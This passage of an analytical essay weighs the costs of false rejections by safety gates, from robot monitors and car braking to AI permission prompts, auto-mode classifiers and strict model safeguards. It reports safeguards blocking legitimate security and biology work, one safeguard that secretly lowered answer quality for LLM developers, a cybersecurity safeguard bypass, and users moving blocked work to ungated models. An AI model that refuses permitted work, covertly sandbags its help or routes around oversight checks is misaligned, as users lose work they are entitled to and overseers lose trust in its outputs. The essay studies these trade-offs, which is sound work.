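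A correct alarm saves 220 − 133 = 87 steps, equivalent to 0.09 resets. It doesn't save the reset, because a failed run ends in one anyway. A false alarm adds the equivalent of 0.944 + 0.297 = 1.24 resets, because the robot must reset and restart the task. One false alarm therefore cancels the savings from about 14 correct ones. Successful runs also outnumber failing ones by more than six to one, so the highest false alarm rate worth accepting is 1.01%.

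The researchers set the monitor's threshold for false alarms in 5% of successful runs, but the rate on new runs was 7.25%. The monitor added 0.084 resets per completed task, an increase of 28% over never intervening. Even a 5% false alarm rate would have been almost five times the limit. For π0.5, the limit was 0.45% and the actual false alarm rate was 7.04%.

A perfect detector would identify every failing run at the first step (d = 1, t = 0). The highest tolerable false alarm rate for such a detector was 2.8–3.3% for OpenVLA-OFT and 2.0–2.4% for π0.5, depending on when the false alarms occur and how long the interrupted runs would have lasted.

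Good detection scores did not mean that a monitor was better than never intervening. Across several monitors and five measures of accuracy and timing, 61 of 75 results were favourable. None of the 15 results comparing the cost of using each monitor with the cost of never intervening was favourable. Replacing the reset with the recovery script reduced the extra cost by a factor of 3 to 13, but no monitor clearly beat doing nothing in the main tests.

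### How far the result depends on failure rates and prices

Alarms are more useful when the policy fails more often. One weakened policy failed in 87 of 150 runs, and for that policy a detector that caught every failure would still be worth using with a false alarm rate of up to about 10%. Across the weakened policies, one type of monitor reduced the number of resets per completed task in three of six tests. The largest reduction was 0.043, with a policy that failed 34% of the time.

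The value assigned to robot time matters less. The researchers varied the value of the time used in a typical successful run from 0.05 to 0.5 resets, and the monitor that detects lack of movement still produced a net loss with OpenVLA-OFT.

The largest omission is physical damage. Every failure in the study was a run that timed out, and the cost model doesn't count broken objects or injuries. Suppose each failed run also does damage worth D resets, and an alarm always comes early enough to prevent it. A correct alarm then saves 0.09 + D. The term C also rises by 0.159 × D, because a fresh attempt might fail and do damage too. The limit then reaches the monitor's actual false alarm rate of 7.25% when D is about 0.6, so the monitor that looked wasteful would be worth using if D were any higher.

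The study's evidence against monitors is strong for robots that usually succeed and whose failures only waste time. It has little bearing on robots that can hurt someone, except to show that the operator needs to know whether the alarm comes before the injury.

### When the fallback does harm

So far, a rejection has cost only time and money. If the fallback can cause the same kind of harm as the proposal, with probability h, every rejection has an expected cost of R + h × A. The operator should then reject only when

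q > h + R ÷ A

With A = 1,000R, a fallback that causes harm once in 500 uses raises the threshold from 0.1% to 0.3%. Rejecting a proposal whose probability of causing harm is below 0.3% does more harm than good.

The earlier finding that a monitor can make a drone's emergency landing less safe builds on an experiment in *Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing* (Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet, 2022). In the experiment, a drone about 50 metres above a city has to land. A neural network labels the camera images, and the software finds and ranks possible landing sites. The monitor checks the top-ranked site first and moves on to the next if it rejects that one. If it rejects them all, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute where it is, even above a road.

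The basic monitor checks each site again at higher resolution. A stricter version also rejects a site when the network gives an uncertain prediction about whether it contains something dangerous. The researchers tested both on 70 images, first unaltered and then with five kinds of fault. Safety gain is how much the monitor lowered the average hazard score of the chosen site, on a scale from 0 to 1.

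| Images | Monitor | Unsafe sites caught | Safe sites rejected | Safety gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | basic | 82% | 11% | 0.144 |
| Unaltered | stricter | 90% | 19% | 0.122 |
| Shifted pixels | basic | 70% | 14% | 0.134 |
| Shifted pixels | stricter | 81% | 25% | 0.053 |
| Motion blur | basic | 94% | 51% | 0.026 |
| Motion blur | stricter | 97% | 54% | 0.016 |
| Altered brightness | basic | 86% | 17% | 0.144 |
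| Altered brightness | stricter | 93% | 25% | 0.164 |

In five of the six conditions, the stricter monitor caught more unsafe sites than the basic monitor but led to less safe landings. An unsafe site already has the worst possible score on this scale, so rejecting one can't make the outcome worse. The loss must come from the good sites that the stricter monitor rejected. With shifted pixels, those extra false rejections cancelled 60% of the basic monitor's benefit.

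Altered brightness was the exception, but every monitor still improved safety on average in every condition. Guerin and colleagues also point out that slow decisions are dangerous for a drone, which may collide with something or run out of power. The basic monitor took about two seconds per unaltered image, while a version that ran the network repeatedly took about 35 seconds and chose sites hardly any safer.

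### Braking for nothing

A false alarm in an automatic emergency braking system makes the car brake when nothing is in its way. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, began one investigation after 278 complaints about such braking, six of which alleged a collision with minor injuries. NHTSA said that unexpected braking makes a car more vulnerable to being hit from behind.

That investigation grew to cover Honda CR-Vs and Accords from model years 2017 to 2022. By the time NHTSA upgraded it to a fuller engineering analysis, owners had sent in 1,294 complaints. From these and other reports, the agency counted 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents that might relate to the alleged defect. Honda replied that some customers may not have understood the system and its limits. Many owners said dealers couldn't reproduce the problem or had told them the braking was normal.

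NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025) describes a second Honda investigation, which covers an estimated 295,125 Insights and Passports. The agency reviewed 475 reports, three of which alleged a crash.

Needless braking doesn't always lead to collisions. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) closed a case covering 695,000 Teslas after about 25,900 reports, in which the agency identified no collisions. The reports concerned cruise control and other driver assistance, not emergency braking. The cars typically slowed by 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds, and drivers usually overrode the braking with the accelerator. The agency considered the demonstrated hazard low, but said that closing the case did not rule out a defect.

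None of these figures is a false alarm rate, because the documents leave out how often the systems braked correctly and how far the cars drove. Owners also choose whether to complain. But the contrast fits the formula. Gentle braking that a driver can easily cancel has a low h, so more false alarms are acceptable for it than for sudden stops.

### One rule and four responses

Engineers can reduce the cost of false rejections without changing the gate, by choosing a better fallback. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests this on a simulated robot that carries objects past a charged battery. A metal object that touches both terminals can cause a short circuit, so the paper counts a run as hazardous if the object comes within 20 millimetres of both terminals at once.

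They kept the safety rule and its margin fixed and changed only what the robot did when the rule rejected a movement. The table shows results for the rule that rejects movements that would bring the object close to both terminals. Most rows are based on 192 runs.

| Response to a rejection | Tasks completed | Runs with a hazard | Steps with a rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 44.8% | 26.9% | – |
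| Hold position | 14.6% | 3.6% | 20.6% |
| Retreat from the terminals | 42.7% | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| Make the smallest correction that the rule allows | 46.9% | 14.1% | 1.7% |
| Try a list of alternatives, closest to the original first | 50.0% | 21.9% | 3.5% |

Holding position reduced the number of completed tasks by two thirds and was no safer than retreating. The filter also intervened ten times as often, probably because a robot that stays in place keeps proposing the movement that the rule just rejected. The two smaller corrections preserved the task but left the object near the edge of the danger zone, where it was more likely to end up too close.

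A broader rule, which rejects movements close to either terminal, makes many more false rejections, since one terminal alone is harmless. On a different set of simulated workbenches, with both rules set to 20 millimetres, the broad rule would have rejected 10.9% of the robot's steps and the narrow one 0.2%. About 98% of the broad rule's rejections there involved only one terminal. In the main test, however, with its margin reduced to 10 millimetres and retreat, the better fallback, as the response, the broad rule had the same hazard rate as the narrow one and completed almost as many tasks (44.3%).

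The pattern held when the researchers placed the battery somewhere new in each run. Holding reduced the task completion rate from 75.5% to 54.2%, and retreating reduced it to 70.3%. With a second robot policy, retreating lowered the hazard rate and holding left it unchanged. Cao and colleagues gave the filter exact positions from the simulator and measured distance rather than whether a short circuit occurred. Retreating suits a hazard that depends on closeness, but it might be a poor response if the danger were dropping the object.

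Because R depends on the fallback, the right threshold does too. An engineer who replaces a slow reset with a quick retreat lowers R, and should then make the gate stricter if nothing else has changed.

### Spurious shutdowns in process plants

Chemical plants and refineries have long used automatic systems that shut down a process when, for example, the pressure gets too high. Process engineers describe such a system with two figures. The probability of failure on demand is the chance that it fails to act when it should. The spurious trip rate is how often it shuts the process down unnecessarily, usually stated per year.

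The figures often pull in opposite directions. In an invented plant, each pressure sensor has a 1% chance of missing a real hazard and gives one false signal a year, which lasts a day. A real hazard occurs once in ten years. A false shutdown costs $200,000, and a missed hazard costs $50 million. If the sensors fail independently, the engineer has these options:

| Arrangement | Chance of missing a hazard | False shutdowns | Expected cost per year |
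|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1% | 1 a year | $250,000 |
| Two sensors, either can shut the plant down | 0.01% | 2 a year | $401,000 |
| Two sensors, both must agree | 2% | 1 in 180 years | $101,000 |
| Three sensors, any two must agree | 0.03% | 1 in 60 years | $5,000 |

An engineer who looked only at missed hazards would choose the second arrangement, which has the most false shutdowns. When false shutdowns are counted too, the three-sensor arrangement is clearly attractive because it greatly reduces both errors, though it needs more sensors. Real sensors don't fail independently, because one blocked pipe can affect all of them, so the actual gain is smaller.

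Developers of AI systems could report both errors in the same way, but voting would not help all of them. Voting works when several sensors measure the same thing. The three runway monitors described earlier each detect a different problem, so requiring two to agree would let through many images that only one could catch.

### The dispute over a single exchange rate

If the plant can afford only two sensors, requiring both to agree is the better choice under the expected-cost rule. This saves the owner an expected $300,000 a year, but the sensors miss a hazard about once in 500 years instead of once in 100,000.

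Critics of the rule would object that the owner gets the savings from fewer shutdowns, while the people who live next to the plant bear most of that risk and gain nothing. If one of them dies, the savings don't go to that person and couldn't undo the death. Adding everyone's gains and losses together treats the neighbours as if they had agreed to the exchange. On this view, no number of avoided shutdowns can justify exposing them to a serious risk.

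Irreversible harm also weakens the case for averaging. A company that occasionally breaks a parcel can pay for it from the profits on the rest, so the average cost is a sensible guide. But a gate with a threshold of 0.1% may accept 1,000 proposals that each carry almost that much risk, which makes the chance that at least one does harm about 63%. Later successes don't make up for that harm if it destroys the plant or kills someone.

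Defenders of the rule can answer that any threshold implies an exchange rate, and that leaving it unstated only makes it harder for the neighbours to challenge. For example, rejecting above a risk of 1% implies that a false acceptance is 99 times as bad as a false rejection. This is a good argument for publishing the rate, but it doesn't show that the rate applies to risks of any size. People can accept a small risk from a plant without agreeing that a large enough profit would justify any risk.

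Another answer is to give irreversible harm a much larger penalty. This makes the gate stricter, but with any finite penalty, enough small savings will still outweigh a death. An infinite penalty avoids that, but the gate then has to reject every proposal with any risk of irreversible harm, which in practice means all of them.

A more workable approach is to set a limit on the risk to each group of people and compare costs only among the options that meet it. Suppose the plant's neighbours insist on no more than one missed hazard in 10,000 years. That rules out the single sensor and the pair that must agree. The other two arrangements meet the limit, and the three-sensor version is cheaper. The owner can still avoid needless shutdowns, but cannot save money by exposing the neighbours to more risk than the limit allows.

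Setting limits is harder when both errors can injure people, because a stricter gate lowers the risk to one group and raises it for another. A car that fails to brake may hit a pedestrian, and one that brakes unnecessarily may injure the driver behind. Always giving priority to preventing false acceptances would ignore people like that driver.

US regulators are now dealing with this problem in automatic emergency braking. Their standard requires systems that work at up to 90 mph, and the final rule includes procedures for testing false activation. In a press release of November 24, 2026, *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, NHTSA announced a proposal to move the deadline for major carmakers from 2029 to 2031. The agency's main reason was that current systems don't consistently avoid collisions at high speed or in low light. It also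 asked for data on false braking and the safety risks of unexpected braking.

Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the proposal "an unnecessary delay" that puts road users in further danger, as Perez (2026) reports in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*. The delay does harm if better braking would prevent deaths before 2031, but introducing the new systems sooner could also do harm if they brake needlessly at motorway speeds. Complaint counts aren't enough to tell which harm is larger. We would need crash rates per mile for both kinds of error, measured on the systems that carmakers would install to meet the standard.

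## How low acceptance leads people to bypass a gate

The costs described so far apply when the gate checks every proposal. People who lose enough work to false rejections may switch the gate off, override it, loosen it, or move their work to a system without one. If enough of them do, a strict gate can leave deployment less safe overall than a looser gate would.

### The argument and its premises

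The argument has five premises:

1. Users notice the false rejections.
2. The rejections lower users' trust in the gate, or cost them more than they will put up with.
3. Another way of getting the work done exists.
4. Users take it.
5. The work that goes that way is no safer than the rest.

False rejections waste work, but they don't lead users to bypass the gate if users don't notice them, don't mind them or have no alternative. Bypassing the gate doesn't reduce safety if users do it only for harmless work.

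### How little bypass cancels a stricter gate

Let F be the gate's false accept rate and b the share of proposals that avoid the gate. Every unsafe proposal that avoids the gate gets through, so

effective false accept rate = (1 − b) × F + b

If a gate accepts 1% of unsafe proposals (F = 1%) and people bypass it for 5% of them (b = 5%), the share that gets through is 0.95 × 1% + 5% = 5.95%. A looser gate with F = 3% that nobody bypasses would let through about half as many. Tightening a gate from 3% to 1% therefore doesn't reduce the number of unsafe proposals that get through if it leads people to bypass the gate for about 2% of them (b = 2/99).

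This assumes that the bypassed proposals have the average mix of risk. The share of *unsafe* proposals that bypass the gate is what matters, and it can be far from b. The table keeps F at 1% and b at 5%.

| Risk of the bypassed work, compared with average | Unsafe proposals that avoid the gate | Effective false accept rate |
|---|---|---|
| None of it is unsafe | 0% | 1% |
| One fifth | 1% | 1.99% |
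| The same | 5% | 5.95% |
| Three times | 15% | 15.85% |

At a 5% bypass rate, the strict gate still beats the 3% gate as long as the work that bypasses it is less than about 40% as risky as average.

The risk depends heavily on whether people bypass the gate before or after it rejects something, because rejected proposals are riskier than average whenever the gate is better than chance. Suppose a gate receives 10,000 proposals, 100 of them unsafe, and stops 99 of the unsafe ones and 495 of the safe ones. A tired user then overrides half of the rejections without looking. Only 297 proposals, or 3% of the total, bypass the gate, so the formula would predict that 4% of unsafe proposals get through. But about 50 of those 297 are unsafe, so about half of the 100 unsafe proposals get through.

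A user who investigates each rejection can do much better. If that user overrides the gate's rejection of 300 of the safe proposals and one of the unsafe ones, the effective rate is only 2%, and the user recovers about 60% of the lost work.

An override also doesn't prove that the gate was wrong. Suppose a doctor's software warns that two drugs taken together can damage the kidneys. The doctor knows this, has already arranged weekly blood tests, and overrides the alert. The hazard is real, but the decision may still be sound. A hospital that counted only overrides wouldn't know how many alerts were false or how many overrides were dangerous.

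The route around the gate may also have some protection. If it misses a share G of unsafe proposals, the effective rate is (1 − b)F + bG. For example, when F is 1%, sending 5% of proposals to a second gate that misses 20% of hazards gives an effective rate of 1.95%, compared with 5.95% if that route had no protection.

### Machine guards that workers defeat

People have long disabled safety equipment in factories. DGUV, the German social accident insurance body, surveyed 839 people between 2020 and 2022, most of them workplace safety professionals. In DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, respondents estimated that workers had defeated the safeguards on 27.2% of machines, 17.2% temporarily for a particular task and 10% permanently. Permanent changes also endanger people who don't know about them.

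The tasks respondents named most often were clearing faults (63%), setting up and adjusting machines (52%) and repairs (51%). In all three, workers often need to watch the machine move or control it precisely, and a guard may prevent that. The type of safeguard mattered too. About 45% of respondents said workers frequently or permanently defeated movable guards, such as doors that stop the machine when opened. For light barriers and similar devices, which get in the way less, the figure was 15%.

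These answers support the premise that people bypass protection that blocks their work, but they don't show that the protection was wrong to block it. Reaching into a moving machine to clear a jam is dangerous, so blocking it may be a correct rejection. DGUV says workers have an incentive to defeat the guard when the manufacturer provides no safe way of doing the job. Making the guard more accurate would not help them, but a slow, safe mode for clearing jams might.

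The tasks that lead workers to bypass safeguards are probably riskier than average. A worker clearing a fault is closer to the moving parts than one watching normal production. Half of the respondents knew of an accident or near accident that a defeated safeguard had caused at a company they worked for or supervised. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022) reports an estimate of about 10,000 injuries a year in Germany from such tampering.

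Managers also seem to influence tampering. In workplaces where managers tolerated it, respondents estimated that 33% of machines were affected, compared with 22.9% elsewhere, and 36.8% reported an accident from it, compared with 17.9%. Tolerance may cause tampering, but managers who tolerate it may also neglect training and maintenance. Small firms had more tolerance and more tampering than large ones.

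The survey is also weak evidence of a trend. *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006) drew on questionnaires from about 1,000 safety experts and a closer study of about 200 machines. DGUV reported the result as tampering on at least 37% of stationary industrial machines. Most respondents to the newer survey believed that tampering had declined in the previous decade, yet their estimate for wood and metal companies was still 39.6%. Both figures are experts' estimates, and the newer survey recruited partly through trade fairs and social media, so it may have attracted people already worried about the problem.

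### Lane warnings that drivers switch off

Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety checked the settings of cars that owners brought in for servicing. WTOP's *Study* (2017) reports that lane-keeping systems were on in only 51% of cars at 14 dealerships around Washington, DC. Some drivers complained of false alerts caused by unclear lane markings.

IIHS's *Lane maintenance systems still a turnoff for many drivers* recounts an earlier survey by the institute, in which only a third of Hondas had lane departure warning switched on, while all but one had forward collision warning on. Most owners had therefore kept one warning and rejected the other, so a general dislike of safety technology can't explain the difference.

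Drivers might turn warnings off because of false alerts, but also because of accurate alerts they didn't want. A driver who drifts over the line on an empty road, or changes lanes without signalling, may get a correct warning and still find it irritating. A later survey of speed warnings suggests that irritation plays a part. The warning was on in 71% of cars with a visual version but only 14% of cars with an audible one, although both respond to the same event. Differences in factory settings may account for some of the gap.

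By that later survey, drivers had largely stopped switching lane systems off. IIHS's *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention* (2024) reports that the systems were on in 87% of nearly 2,400 cars. Cox, Reagan and Cicchino (2025), in *Drivers’ use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention*, observed systems that keep their last setting when the car restarts, so if a system was on, its driver had usually not switched it off.

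In the meantime, more carmakers had started using vibration instead of sound, and nearly all the cars could now steer gently back into the lane instead of only warning the driver. More than half had moved the off switch from a button to a settings menu, and drivers of those cars were more likely to have the system on. The improvement therefore reflects both a less annoying gate and a less convenient bypass, and comparing two surveys can't show how much each contributed.

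### The emergency braking that Uber disabled

Developers can also weaken a gate themselves. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Streetsblog LA's *How Uber's Self-Driving System Failed to Brake and Avoid Killing Elaine Herzberg* (2018) quotes the first findings of the US National Transportation Safety Board. Uber told the board that it did not enable emergency braking while the computer was driving, "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior". Uber relied on the human operator to intervene, but it had not designed the system to alert them.

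The same article cites a report, based on two anonymous sources at Uber, that the company had also made the braking system less sensitive to unidentified objects. According to a journalist at *Ars Technica*, the likely reason was that more cautious software brakes unnecessarily more often, which makes the ride less comfortable, and Uber wanted to carry paying passengers by the end of the year. This evidence is weaker than Uber's own statement to investigators, but consistent with it.

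According to NTSB documents released in 2019, the car could not predict the actions of jaywalkers and was not designed to brake hard to reduce the severity of an unavoidable crash (Insurance Journal, 2019). The car was a Volvo, and Heavy Duty Trucking reports that its built-in collision warning and automatic emergency braking were off whenever Uber's system was running.

In the formula, b was 100% for emergency braking, and G was the miss rate of a single person who got no alarm. Concern about needless or erratic braking clearly shaped that design, but this doesn't prove that the concern caused the death. Emergency braking helps only if the car recognises the danger in time, and this car had trouble recognising pedestrians outside crossings. The NTSB's list of contributing factors included poor risk assessment, weak oversight of the car's operators and a failure to guard against their complacency.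 It traced all three to Uber's inadequate safety culture. A company with better risk assessment might have accepted the same limit on automatic braking but required an alarm for the operator.

### Controllers who kept responding

People can ignore a gate without switching it off. After enough false alarms, they respond late or not at all to true ones, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. For example, the Air Force pilots described earlier learned to ignore nuisance ground warnings.

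Air traffic controllers provide a counterexample. Their software warns them when two aircraft may come too close. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined radar tracks around 497 of these alerts, 47% of which were false. If false alerts had made controllers stop believing the warnings, those at facilities with more false alerts should have missed more true ones or responded to them more slowly. They did not, and aircraft there did not lose their required separation more often.

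The likely explanation is that the controllers weren't relying on the alerts. They often acted before the alert sounded, because they were already watching the aircraft. Someone who can see the situation independently can easily dismiss a false alert and already knows about the problem when an alert is true.

This evidence is also correlational. Facilities with more false alerts may have busier airspace, which could make their controllers more alert and hide a cry-wolf effect. Still, the result shows that a false alarm rate near 50% does not always destroy the response to true alarms. Controllers also have a radar screen to check alerts against, unlike the many supervisors of AI systems who see only the gate's verdict.

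### Permission prompts in coding agents

The best measurements of bypass in AI come from Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic. In its manual mode, the agent waits for the user's approval before it runs a command or changes a file, so each approval prompt is a gate.

Anthropic's engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97% by August 2026. A high approval rate doesn't by itself prove that users had stopped reading, because a perfectly careful user would approve 97% of commands if 97% were safe. Anthropic points out that users rejected 39% of the plans the agent submitted for approval, but they may have rejected plans more often than commands because the plans were worse.

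A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts off. Across all users, 62% had used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. About half of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week.

Anthropic paid for an experiment on how well people review the prompts they do get. In it, 1,053 professional testers did coding work in a test environment. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it.

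Anthropic also ran the commands past the automated check behind its new auto mode, with this result:

| | Person rejected | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Automated check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Adding the testers' rejections to the automated check's would have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

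The testers also rejected a smaller share of dangerous commands as a session went on, falling from about 17% of those that came early to about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. This fits the idea that repeated needless interruptions weaken attention, although the testers may also have been tired. They had no code of their own to lose, so developers on real projects may be more careful.

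Judging by these numbers, clicking through prompts appears to have done more damage than switching them off. Suppose users catch 13.6% of dangerous commands when they see a prompt. Then 86% of dangerous commands get through with no bypass, and 90% get through if a quarter of them run in sessions without prompts. Bypass reduces safety more when the gate is better. For a gate that misses only 11%, as the automated check did, the same amount of bypass would triple the share that gets through, to 33%.

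### What replaced the prompts

Auto mode lets routine actions through, such as reading files, and sends riskier ones to a classifier, a separate AI model that allows or blocks them. In the version the engineering post describes, a fast filter errs toward blocking, and a slower check with explicit reasoning reviews only the actions the filter flags. Anthropic tested both stages on its employees' real tool calls, on dangerous actions from real sessions, and on invented attempts to leak data.

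| | False reject rate, 10,000 real calls | Missed, 52 real dangerous actions | Missed, 1,000 invented leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removed about 95% of the false rejections but more than doubled the misses. The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 dangerous actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 30%. Anthropic says the change may be worse for someone who reviews every action carefully and better for someone who had turned the prompts off.

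At a false block rate of 0.4% per action, a session with 200 checked actions would have a 55% chance of at least one false block if errors were independent. Anthropic therefore lets the session continue after a block. The agent receives the reason for the block and looks for a safer way to proceed, and a person takes over only after three blocks in a row or 20 in total.

Auto mode does much worse on harder cases. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a test by researchers at HKUST, a Hong Kong university, and ETH Zurich. They wrote 128 scenarios about tasks such as cancelling jobs and cleaning up old code branches, and varied how clearly the user specified the target. Auto mode blocked 22 of the 111 acceptable actions (19.8%) and allowed 115 of the 142 unacceptable ones (81%). These rates don't contradict Anthropic's, because everyday traffic contains far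 fewer borderline requests, but users may face similar rates when they give vague instructions for risky work.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, as graded by a model, appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so part of the gap may reflect different kinds of work. The experiment with testers is better evidence about detection, but it measured only dangerous commands, not how much harmless work either method stops.

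### Complaints about Claude Fable 5

Anthropic's launch of Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026 was a larger test of a deliberately strict gate. Classifiers check each request, and a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers any they flag as related to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (using a model's answers to train a competitor). Anthropic warned that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests, but said they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

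That figure is an intervention rate, so it includes correct rejections. It also averages over people with very different work. In a hypothetical case where biologists account for 3% of sessions and trigger the safeguards in all of them, the overall rate would be about 4% even if everyone else triggered them in only 1% of theirs. Interventions were in fact concentrated in biology. Anthropic says in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis recorded a fallback on about 8% of the tasks in its main index, though that is a share of tasks, not sessions, and comes from a different mix of work.

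Researchers complained at once. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who had just joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch", according to Silicon Canals. A fourth safeguard drew sharper criticism. When it detected that a user was developing large language models, it lowered the quality of Fable 5's help without telling the user.

Users can't react to a rejection they don't notice, so the argument that rejections lead people to bypass a gate doesn't apply when the rejections are hidden. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced, Anthropic gave a further reason for hiding its safeguard: users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be more robust, while an invisible one can be narrower and cause very few false positives. But users who get a worse answer without knowing it can't appeal, correct the mistake or go elsewhere, and they may distrust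 every other answer once they find out. Anthropic apologised, made the safeguard visible and told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

The gate then became stricter on cybersecurity and looser on biology. On June 12, the US government restricted access to the model after Amazon researchers found a way past its cybersecurity safeguards, and Anthropic suspended it for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the version that returned on July 1 blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often. it-daily's *Disappointment Follows the Relaunch of Claude Fable 5* describes users' complaints that the filters blocked many software tasks. In August, a retrained biology classifier cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests.

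Anthropic defends the strict launch by arguing that waiting for a more precise biology classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everybody, including people who never ask about biology. This is a reasonable argument for accepting many false rejections for a limited time, even if they burden biologists, but it weakens the longer they last.

None of these complaints measures bypass, because users may complain without leaving or leave without complaining. Estimating b would require counting how many people with flagged requests moved that work to another system.

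### Blocked incident analysis

A few people have described moving blocked work to another model. In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Its staff wanted to use AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions. They first tried commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked their requests, which contained real attack commands, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). They then moved the work to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that they ran on their own computers. Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face, in a later report, identified Anthropic's Opus and Fable as the models that had refused much of the work.

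The first four premises held in this case, but the fifth did not, because the work that bypassed the gate was legitimate defence. Hugging Face also benefited from the move because the stolen credentials in the log never left its own systems. It said the episode was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

In August, security researchers at Cisco Talos used the case to argue that safeguards burden defenders but not attackers. Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* says that the switch delayed Hugging Face's response. In its first account, Hugging Face stressed that AI analysis had reduced days of work to hours. Both can be true, since the analysis could have started late and still been fast.

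Cisco Talos advises security teams to measure how often models refuse their work and to keep an alternative under their own control, but it gives no refusal rate. It also wants the organisation to set its own safeguards on that alternative, which would keep G below 100% in the formula. Without those safeguards, a team would be using a model with no gate for exactly the requests that a gate had flagged.

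Cisco Talos also says that state-sponsored attackers who lost access to hosted models moved to models they run themselves. If so, both defenders and attackers bypass the gate, and the work that bypasses it could be more or less risky on average than ordinary requests. The attackers would have a reason to move even if the gate made no false rejections, so their bypass isn't a cost of low acceptance.

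Two other cases come from individuals. A security researcher at Suzu Labs told SC Media that he still used Claude Opus 4.6 because newer models blocked more legitimate analysis. In ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a software engineer describes being stopped while fixing a security flaw in a product he was responsible for, then finishing the work with an open-weight model. Together with the Hugging Face case, these show that capable people can and do bypass a gate. They can't show how common this is, because people who had no trouble with the safeguards had little reason to write about them.

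### Remedies

Better discrimination is the most attractive remedy because it can reduce false rejections without letting more hazards through. The two-stage check in auto mode is a partial example. If the fast filter's scores for safe and dangerous actions followed two bell curves of equal width, raising its threshold until it stopped only 0.4% of safe actions would have made it miss about 41% of dangerous ones, compared with 17% for the two stages together. The extra reasoning therefore seems to have improved discrimination rather than just moving the threshold, though 52 dangerous actions are too few to be sure. The reduction in biology fallbacks is harder to judge. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier would still generally trigger on harmful requests, but ruling out looser rules as part of the improvement would require the miss rates before and after the change.

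Factory safety experts also prefer this approach. In the DGUV survey, 72% chose intelligent safeguards, such as cameras that can tell a person from a machine, as a way to help prevent tampering. Clear commitment from management came next, at 67%. These are opinions, not trial results.

A milder fallback makes each rejection less annoying without changing the error rates. Users have less reason to leave if a coding agent finds another way to continue, or a weaker model answers the question, than if they get a refusal. This fails if the fallback rejects the same work. Opus has its own safeguards and was one of the models that refused much of Hugging Face's analysis, although it might have been good enough for an everyday health question.

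Appeals can correct individual mistakes if they are fast. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* invites users to report wrongly blocked requests. These reports help improve later versions but don't complete the blocked task. According to the same page, Anthropic tries to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards by charging for some requests that it blocks before giving any answer. It does this only in categories where false positives are rarest, which makes sense because a user who pays for a false rejection has one more reason to go elsewhere.

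Verified access lets a gate treat a known security team differently from an anonymous user. Knowing who the user is can reduce both false rejections and false acceptances. Anthropic offers such programmes for cybersecurity and biology. The engineer who left objected that he would have to wait several business days, hand over identity documents and give up protections on his data, with no guarantee of approval. Verification helps with incident response only if the team is verified beforehand. It also creates a new risk, because someone who steals a verified account gets past the stricter gate.

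Making bypass harder can work when the gate's operator controls the alternatives. Carmakers moved the off switch into a menu, and auto mode ignores users' broadest permission rules. Both changes came with a less annoying gate. If an operator blocks a bypass without improving the gate, users still lose the same work, and some may find a route that the operator can't see. The provider of a hosted model has little control over the alternatives, since its customers can run another model.

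Where overrides remain possible, they should be temporary and leave a record. They should expire because, as DGUV's distinction between temporary and permanent tampering shows, a guard left off after a repair endangers the next worker, who doesn't know it is off. IIHS suggests a similar design for speed warnings, which would switch back on each time the car starts. A log of who overrode what and why lets engineers find the rejections that users keep having to correct, and lets managers see which overrides they are tolerating. Publishing an override rate would also require this log.

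The last option is to loosen the gate. Moving from a 1% to a 3% false accept rate is worthwhile only if it brings about two in every hundred unsafe proposals back through the gate, and an operator can't tell from complaints whether it would. The operator could find out by randomly assigning users to the two settings, where the stakes allow it, and recording both the unsafe proposals each gate accepts and the proposals that bypass it. If the strict group bypasses the gate no more often than the other group, the operator should keep the strict setting and look for safer ways to help people whose proposals it rejects.

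## What a gate's published results should contain

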